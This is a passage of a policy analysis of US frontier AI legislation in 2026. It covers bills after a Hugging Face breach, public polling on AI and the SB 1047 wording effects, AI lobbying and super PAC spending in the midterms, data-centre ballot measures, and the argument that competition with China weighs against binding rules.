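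By early December, no frontier AI law that legislators began writing after the breach had been enacted. SB 813 and AB 1405 both dated from 2025. Newsom did accept compulsory audits of companion chatbots in September. According to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", requires independent child safety audits of these chatbots and sets penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child. Child safety had been a concern in California long before July.

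Members of Congress also organised in two ways that did not require committee approval. On 16 September, Saxena reports, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. One of them, Sam Liccardo of California, complained that Congress was waiting for documented harm before acting, as it had with social media. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues say will advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

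Officials who already had legal powers moved faster than legislators. Within five months of the breach, the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general had sued OpenAI.

### What else could explain the change

The whole House and a third of the Senate were up for election on 3 November, so members had a reason to announce bills in September and October regardless of what had happened at Hugging Face. The superintelligence ban, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act all appeared in the six weeks before the vote.

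Opinion was also moving before July, as Trahan's reaction to Mythos showed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told the Los Angeles Times that a bipartisan bill as good as the FRONTIER Act would have been "a pipe dream" until recently, and described a shift over several months.

Companies had also begun to change their positions. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, notes that OpenAI endorsed Illinois's bill after opposing similar ones. The bill was already law by the time of the attack.

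State bill counts cannot show whether the 2026 security incidents led to more legislation, because most legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions by July. In most states, a legislator responding to the incidents would have had to wait until 2027 to introduce a bill. Laws enacted late in the year come from the few states still in session, chiefly California, and often from bills that were well advanced before the incidents.

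The AI Risk Evaluation Act's federal tests would check for loss of control, so the breach should have helped it more than most bills. It stayed in the Senate Commerce Committee under the same chair, which is some evidence that the breach did not have a large effect on legislation.

### What earlier disasters did to legislatures

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people in and around the US government, argues that advocates usually have their solutions ready and wait for a "policy window", a short period when they can attach them to a problem that others suddenly care about. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills fit this account well, since their sponsors had text ready.

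Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that a sudden disaster can push a subject up the congressional agenda, but that the effect depends largely on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Earthquakes had scientists and engineers who pressed for better preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Frontier AI is closer to earthquakes in this respect, because several advocacy groups had already helped to write bills.

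The closest precedent in Birkland's book is the Exxon Valdez, the tanker that ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, partly because the House and Senate disagreed over whether a federal law should displace stricter state laws. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, 17 months after the spill, and left states free to pass stricter laws. By that standard, five months is too short to judge the effect of the Hugging Face breach, and Trahan's move to a federal floor resembles how Congress ended the earlier dispute. However, the public could see the spilled oil along hundreds of miles of coast, while the breach happened on computers and injured nobody.

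Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public interest in a problem tends to fade once people realise what it would cost to solve. Bills prompted by the breach face that risk, because sponsors will have to start again in January if their bills are still pending.

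## Opinion polls and the 2026 elections

In polls since at least 2023, most Americans have said they want AI development to slow down. Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law, and when AI became an election issue in November 2026, the debate was mostly about data centres.

### Polls on the pace of AI

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow in a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

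Other polls have found similar views. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

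The gap between the parties varies more from poll to poll. In the Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In a late May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought so.

### How wording moved the SB 1047 polls

California voters gave opposite answers about SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, depending on who wrote the question.

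| Poll date, 2024 | Who wrote the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | A sponsor of the bill | 77% | – |
| 9 July | Supporters | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | Supporters | 65% | – |
| 9–12 August | Opponents | 28% | 46% |
| Released late August | Supporters | 70% | – |
| 13–14 September | One person from each side | 62% | 25% |

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stricter AI rules, ran the July poll online with 1,000 Californians. According to its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the question said the bill would require companies to "conduct safety tests" and make them liable for catastrophes if they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then summarised the arguments on both sides, including opponents' warnings about red tape and companies leaving the state.

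The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the August poll that had the opposite result. The firm Bold Decision asked 1,005 likely voters about a law under which "small startup companies" might be fined tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". The question included the argument that companies might move away, but no argument for the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) prints the whole questionnaire, which shows that respondents had just read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs.

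The line about start-ups was misleading, since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came from the bill's language on penalties. The institute's question was fairer but not neutral, because it described the bill in terms of tests and precautions and did not mention audits or the new regulator that the bill then included.

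The institute wrote the September poll's questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who is sceptical of AI regulation. They told 1,018 likely voters about the audits, a new state board, the attorney general's power to sue and the danger opponents saw to open-source AI. The result, 62% in favour and 25% against, is the most trustworthy of the six.

Even in that poll, support depended on how the pollsters asked. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, support fell from 62% to 54% when voters had to choose between the two sides' arguments, and to 48% when they saw lists of well-known people and groups on each side. Answers about who should regulate AI also varied with the question. In the Chamber's poll, voters preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, 47%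 wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to leave the matter to Washington.

These polls differed in sample and date as well as wording, so the gap between their results is not an exact measure of the effect of wording. A survey experiment would isolate that effect by asking random halves of one sample different versions of a question.

### Questions that mention China

Pollsters have presented the argument about competition with China to Americans in several ways, though press reports of the polls do not describe giving different wordings to separate groups of respondents. In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 people for the AI Policy Institute on the argument that it is better for America to have superintelligence than for China to have it. A majority rejected all five phrasings of the argument, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. In the same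 poll, 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence.

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage the risks, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development.

When people do not have to choose between outpacing China in AI and slowing AI development, they tend to want both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September 2026 said the United States must develop AI faster than China. They also wanted development to slow down, though very few wanted it to stop. The September poll by the Associated Press suggests that human control matters more to people than competing with China, since eight in ten rated the first highly important and slightly under half said the same of the second.

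### Support and salience

A bill can have broad support in polls but low salience, meaning that the subject has little effect on how people vote. Legislators then risk little by opposing it.

In the institute's July 2024 poll on SB 1047, 52% of voters wanted Governor Newsom to sign the bill and 14% wanted a veto. But 38% were not sure how their state representatives should vote, and 47% said a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their own vote. Another 38% would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported it, and 16% would be less likely. The companies that opposed the bill cared about it far more than the average supporter did, and term limits barred Newsom from running for governor again.

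Voters also disagree about who should write the rules. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. In a 2026 poll, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly (Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, so neither gains much from the issue. A politician can therefore agree with the majority that AI needs rules and still find a popular reason to vote against any particular bill.

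### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. By December they held at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They also took six governorships from Republicans and now have full control of six more state governments. These state gains may matter more for frontier bills than the wins in Congress, because Democrats controlled the governments of all three states that have enacted frontier safety laws.

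Some winners had campaigned on AI or already legislated on it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification, according to Crowell & Moring. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, who proposes to ban superintelligence, won a Senate seat, and William Lawrence, who called for a pause in AI development, won a House seat.

The 56% figure comes from an NBC News exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters called the subject crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called it a major factor. They say the question was about data centres, while Lau and colleagues say it was about AI and data centres. Either way, it did not cover testing or safety rules.

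A "major factor" is also a low bar, because voters can name as many as they like. In its own exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick the single most important issue, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. AI clearly mattered more to voters than in 2024, but still much less than the issues that usually decide elections.

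AI's effect on the elections is hard to separate from that of Donald Trump, whose approval rating was 38% in early exit polls. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their AI records and classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day as AI "boosters". That figure is hard to interpret without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. In the same ratings, the average Democrat and the average Republican differed clearly only on data centres and were close on safety and regulation. If these ratings are right, the election changed Congress's views on data centres more than those on safety rules.

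### The votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. They chose the more restrictive option on 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

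Other counts differ, mainly because votes that favoured limits on data centres did not all approve limits. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped them. Crowell & Moring write that voters passed more than 40 restrictive measures, which seems to add the two together. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio, citing a consultancy's tracker. Ballotpedia lists 15 approved restrictive measures and six defeated pro-development measures in Ohio, which also makes 21, so the tracker's figure probably includes both. The tracker may also cover a few measures that Ballotpedia left out.

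Only five of the 41 measures were full bans, and three were six-month moratoriums. Nine were not binding. The most common limit was a cap on a facility's electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of support for model testing, because a testing rule would not reduce a data centre's noise or anyone's electricity bill. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)). When asked for reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry. A local restriction also leaves the developer free to train the same model somewhere else.

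The two opinions overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expect AI to help society were more open to one. Many in the first group might well support safety tests, but they might instead be worried about jobs. In a survey reported in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters leaned towards economic disruption over loss of human control as the greater worry.

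At most, the votes support limiting computing power, since fewer data centres would eventually mean less of it. But Senator Sanders's bill to halt new data centres has been in committee since March.

### Which instruments the public favours

The July 2024 poll provides the most detailed evidence on individual measures because it asked about the parts of SB 1047 separately. However, it is more than two years old and covers only California, and supporters wrote the questions. The last column shows what happened to each part in SB 53.

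| Part of SB 1047 | Support | Oppose | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown capability | 73% | 6% | No |
| Cybersecurity, testing, safety protocols and risk management | 73% | 9% | Partly, as published safety plans |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70% | 9% | No |
| Tests for catastrophic capabilities | 67% | 11% | No, only summaries of the company's own assessments |
| Checks on cloud customers | 59% | 11% | No |
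| Public computing cluster | 54% | 11% | Yes, if the state funds it |
| New state regulator | 53% | 13% | No |

Voters supported every part, and they supported duties on companies more than a new agency to enforce them. The differences in support mostly reflect how many people were unsure, since opposition never exceeded 13%. Required testing and liability were about equally popular, so the poll is not evidence that the public prefers testing-based rules to structural ones.

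Public support for audits and licences is harder to judge. The joint poll of September 2024 listed audits among the bill's requirements, but voters could only accept or reject the whole bill. The nearest figure for licensing is from July 2023, when 56% of 1,001 people supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)). Such an agency would not necessarily issue licences.

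These results would have been a poor guide to what passed. Legislators dropped the shutdown requirement, which almost nobody opposed, and kept the computing cluster, which was among the least popular parts but cost companies nothing. Among measures with majority support, the strength of company opposition seems to predict the outcome better than the level of voter support.

Opinion has also been too steady to explain the timing of legislation. In the 2023 poll that Axios reported, 72% of respondents wanted to slow AI development, before any state had a frontier AI law. The majorities in 2026 polls are about the same size, although the questions differ. Between those dates, SB 1047 failed and three states passed weaker laws.

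## Lobbying, campaign money and company positions

Company opposition was a better predictor than voters' opinions of which parts of SB 1047 would survive. Since 2023, AI developers and their investors have greatly increased their spending on lobbying and elections, and some have changed which rules they will accept.

### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby in Washington must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023. The table draws mainly on *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), two analyses by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Anthropic's total for 2024 comes from TechCrunch.

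| Company | 2024 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $24m | $26.3m | $6.0m |
| Alphabet (Google) | About $15m | $16.6m | $5.3m |
| Microsoft | About $10m | $10.1m | $3.0m |
| OpenAI | About $1.8m | $3.0m | $1.2m |
| Anthropic | $0.7m | $3.1m | $2.0m |

In 2025 Meta spent more than four times as much on lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but the two smaller companies are catching up. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives third-quarter spending of $1.53 million for OpenAI and $2.11 million for Anthropic. After nine months, both had passed their totals for 2025.

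Safety bills are only one reason for the increase. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic, which forced its models offline and set off hurried negotiations, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Those controls would have given the company reason to lobby even if Congress had no AI bills.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent $120,000 that summer, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that by 2025 the firm had 42 lobbyists working on AI, one more than IBM. It also found that 3,570 people, 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI in 2025, up from 11% in 2022. Most of them also lobby on other subjects.

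### What the filings leave out

A lobbying report does not have to state whether the company supports or opposes a bill. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 discloses $890,000 of spending on "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" and names no bills. Another *Lobbying Report* (2026), for April to June 2026, matches Axios' account of Anthropic's filing and names more than a dozen bills, on subjects such as chip exports, military AI and children's safety. It does not name the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill or the AI LEAD Act, though a broad entry like "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" could cover both.

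The reports also do not break down spending by subject, so they don't show how much of Meta's $26.3 million concerned AI. They leave out campaign donations and most advertising. Companies can also lobby through trade associations such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 and had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than any company.

Lobbying totals vary with the counting method. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios reports $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for Google's parent company, presumably because the larger figure includes other parts of the group. For the third quarter, the filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but that cannot fully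 explain it because both totals rely on the same filings. The watchdog may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

### Sacramento, Albany and Brussels

Technology companies spent $39 million on California politics in 2025, including lobbying, campaigns and donations to nonprofits, according to Pasadena Now (2026). That put the industry alongside oil and gas as the state's top political spender.

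The AI laboratories' share of lobbying spending was very small. OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 on lobbying in California in 2024, its first year there, and just over $155,000 in 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Google spent $10 million in 2024, the year of SB 1047, and more than $3.5 million in 2025. Its 2024 spending was also aimed at a bill to fund journalism, so not all of the $10 million went toward opposing SB 1047.

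Large technology companies have also increased their lobbying on AI in New York since 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025. The legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, so by then companies lobbying on the bill had to persuade the governor.

In Brussels, companies declare their estimated yearly lobbying spending in the EU's Transparency Register. Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog group, estimated from the register in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending 151 million euros a year, up from 113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, at 10 million euros. These totals cover all digital policy, so they do not show what companies spent on the AI Act. The content of the lobbying is sometimes better documented than its cost. TIME reported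 in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI wrote the paper in 2022, the year before Altman called for AI licensing in the Senate.

### Two rival committee networks

American companies and their owners can also try to influence elections by giving to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate.

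Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single, light federal framework in place of state AI laws. Its network reported raising $125 million in 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. One affiliate supports Democrats and another supports Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs issue advertisements and does not have to name its donors.

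Public First, on the other side, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Its main organisation, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Dario Amodei also gave money. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates the AI industry supports.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
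|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41 | 10 |
| Best-known win | Defeat of Alex Bores | Election of Scott Wiener |
| Best-known loss | Darline Graham, South Carolina | Alex Bores |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. The winners it backed also do not necessarily agree with it. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later came out in favour of state AI regulation.

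Leading the Future also supported Jay Obernolte in his June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). He later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would ban state rules and impose stricter duties on developers than any state has. The group may have cared more about the ban than about the federal duties, or it may have wanted access to the Republican most involved in AI legislation.

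### The races that tested them

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for the House in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him.

However, the other side spent more. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, so the difference in AI spending cannot explain the result. Lasher, a former policy director for Governor Hochul, also had her endorsement, that of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and at least $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores was the underdog from the start, and some observers thought the attacks made him better known. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI networks, "I won’t be taking my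 cues from either of you".

Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the race. After objections from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said he would not donate again.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in November. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener had represented the city in the state Senate for years, so he might well have won without the money. In Congress, he wants to fine developers that violate his proposed safety standards and to protect whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring. Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI legislation, also won a House seat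 with Public First's help.

Both networks spent most of their money on primaries and largely withdrew before the general election. An analysis by The Intercept, as summarised by HR NEWS, found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The Intercept attributes the retreat to public hostility to AI. Leading the Future says money is more effective in primaries, where many candidates are little known. Both explanations could be true. Leading the Future's allies returned for one late race, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

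### How company positions changed

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked Congress for licences, tests and audits | Opposed SB 1047 | Opposed SB 53; called federal approval "disastrous" | Endorsed Illinois's audit law; asked for mandatory national rules |
| Anthropic | – | Said SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed SB 53 | Main funder of Public First Action |
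| Google | – | Raised concerns about SB 1047 | Signed the EU Code | Signed the White House accord |
| Meta | – | Opposed SB 1047 | Refused to sign the EU Code | Signed the White House accord |

OpenAI has changed its position the most. It called for licensing in 2023, then opposed SB 1047's milder rules a year later. In March 2025 it offered the federal government voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from regulation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

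By contrast, in 2026 it endorsed a particular bill, in Illinois, that included a compulsory audit. In August it also asked California to require closer monitoring of models during training. On 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

A company can call for national rules and still oppose every bill that would create them. The FRONTIER Act, already before the House in September, included daily fines and a power to suspend models, and a company could want a national standard without either. A company that dislikes state laws can also support "national" rules as a way of asking Congress to override them. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have all opposed state regulation, arguing that a patchwork of laws would be hard to follow.

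Company positions also differ by type of regulation. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licences in 2023 but later went silent or opposed them. Anthropic supported a binding state law on safety plans a year before OpenAI did. Support for audits has grown the most. Business groups opposed SB 53 while it still contained an audit clause, and eight months later OpenAI was supporting a bill with an earlier audit deadline. Anthropic came closest to accepting a release gate when it cautiously supported the amended SB 1047. Amodei preferred liability to detailed rules in 2024, while OpenAI has contested families' lawsuits since they began filing them.

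### Whether spending changes outcomes

Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge of AI lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their data cannot establish this, because they counted lobbyists and did not check whether bills that companies fought failed more often than bills that companies ignored. Congress passes few bills on any subject, so most AI bills would probably have failed even without lobbying.

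*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak relationship between how much money a side had and whether it won. The side defending existing policy usually prevailed. The sample predates AI policy, and a weak relationship across 98 issues does not rule out a strong one in a particular case.

The moratorium on state AI laws fits their findings. Minkin (2025) reports in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* that eight large technology companies spent a record $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, and describes the moratorium as heavily backed by the industry. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The companies were trying to change the law, whereas opponents of a safety bill only have to block a change. Leading the Future's spokesman,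 Jesse Hunt, made the same point after the elections when he said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

### Blocking rules or burdening rivals

AI developers have often opposed rules that would bind them, especially early on, but some have also supported regulation. Legislators removed SB 1047's penalties for harmless violations, SB 53's audits and the RAISE Act's release gate after companies or their trade groups objected. Meta refused to sign the EU Code, which would have added commitments to the duties in the Act. However, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and Anthropic gave about $40 million to help elect candidates who want more regulation.

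The rival account is that large companies support rules that they already meet and that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. SB 53 fits the first half of this, because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks when Anthropic endorsed it. The second half is harder to support, because the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois start at $500 million of yearly revenue, which exempts nearly all smaller competitors. California legislators raised that threshold from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns, but a company that wanted to burden its competitors would have argued for a low threshold.

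The law could still hurt a medium-sized developer. One with revenue of $600 million, for example, would have to pay for the same audit as a company with 50 times the revenue. Andreessen Horowitz has reason to worry about this because it invests in companies that hope to grow past the threshold.

A simpler explanation is that companies accept a rule once they have already paid most of the cost of complying. Illinois's audit, for example, would check a framework that OpenAI already had to write for California. The same explanation fits Anthropic's support for SB 53. Neither company has had to pay the full cost of a release gate, which could delay a product worth billions of dollars, and that may be why opposition to gates has lasted longer than opposition to audits. OpenAI's August 2026 proposals are the main exception, since they would require precautions that its own testing had just lacked.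 After the Hugging Face breach, though, OpenAI would have had to adopt most of those precautions anyway.

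## Competition with China as an argument against binding rules

Opponents of binding AI rules often argue that the rules would let China overtake the United States. This argument lets companies present their commercial interest in moving fast as a matter of national security. But supporters of limits on chip exports also cite competition with China, and by early December 2026 they were close to getting those limits into law.

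### Who has used it

China was a minor theme in the debate over SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) mentioned it once in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that clear federal rules would help the country keep its advantage "against countries like China". This was an argument for federal rules over state ones. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did not mention China when it asked for a veto. In her first letter to Wiener, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned of harm to American competitiveness without naming a competitor (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), but she and Anna Eshoo mentioned China in a later letter.

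The argument became more prominent in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. At a Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In March, responding to a White House request for advice, OpenAI said that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic, in its own response, cited the rivalry as a reason for tighter chip controls and more government testing of models.

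At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of using competition with China to oppose regulation, quotes both remarks. Cruz later wrote the Senate's version of the moratorium on state AI laws. In November, Trump warned that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the states' rules. Leading the Future, the industry-funded super PAC, made much the same argument against New York's RAISE Act.

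Trump went furthest in September 2026, when he told a conference by phone that fears of AI taking over were "a hoax" and that critics were playing into the hands of people who might include China. He softened his position in a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, saying he did not "mind guardrails" but opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

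Many supporters of regulation also want to stay ahead of China. At the May 2025 hearing, Maria Cantwell, who led the fight against the moratorium, said "we want to win against China". In his farewell address that January, President Biden called for both safeguards and American leadership over China.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies six hearings that the Blumenthal-Hawley subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It groups passages by theme to find the narratives that speakers commonly used. This method can identify an argument but cannot show whether it changed a legislator's vote.

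The argument depends on four claims:

1. Rules slow developers down.
2. Slower developers would lose America's lead.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks that the rules reduce.
4. China does not restrict its own companies in a similar way.

### What rules cost in time and money

OpenAI predicted in a letter that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, without giving figures. The trade group CCIA estimated the gains from overriding state laws, but its estimate concerns how fast businesses adopt AI rather than how fast developers build it.

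For a large developer, the direct cost of the rules that have passed is probably small. If a yearly audit cost $10 million, it would take 2% of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, but only 0.05% for one with $20 billion. AI companies in California also attracted enormous investment in 2026, the first year that SB 53 was in force, which is reassuring. But SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047, so the investment does not show that OpenAI's prediction was wrong.

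Delay is a more serious problem than paperwork. Mitt Romney's bill would have given a federal office 90 days to review a model before release, a long time in a field where companies release new models every few months. Lofgren's letter cited Meta's decision in 2024 to keep its advanced multimodal models out of Europe because of European rules. That decision kept a product from European customers but did not stop Meta from developing it. Similarly, a company waiting for Romney's office could have used its new model internally to build the next one. SB 1047 could have slowed research more, because it also restricted internal use.

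Some safety rules could help protect the US lead. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against theft by the most sophisticated hackers, and a foreign competitor that stole a model's weights would benefit from the training without paying for it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, endorsed the bill, according to a copy of Wiener's press release on Longterm Wiki.

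### How far ahead America is

Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a 58 in late September 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). It put two other Chinese models at 45 and 44. The gap of about 12 points is fairly large, since the best American score had risen by only five points that month. But the points do not convert directly into months of lead, and the comparison includes only Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so Chinese companies may have stronger unpublished models.

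Regulation is only one of the things that could change the gap between the United States and China in AI. In written testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan cited reports that the largest American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI that year and that Alibaba would raise its AI spending above its multi-year plan of $50 billion. China's supply of researchers is much closer to America's. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports that 28% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 came from the United States and 26% from China. China is short of advanced chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that it was probably "many years behind" in making its own.

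With these advantages, American developers would probably keep their lead even if they had to publish a safety plan or undergo a yearly audit. The argument about competition with China is more plausible against the Sanders-Casar superintelligence bill, which would pause work on every leading model. Chinese developers could catch up during a pause of two or three years if they were not also required to stop.

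Some critics doubt that the United States and China are in a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the race narrative is largely "a fiction" that Western actors promote and some profit from, and that American companies are mostly racing one another. Chan likewise told the committee that China was "pursuing a different approach to AI". Even if these critics are right, a Chinese company could overtake American ones without its government trying to win a race.

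### Whether the lead is worth the risk

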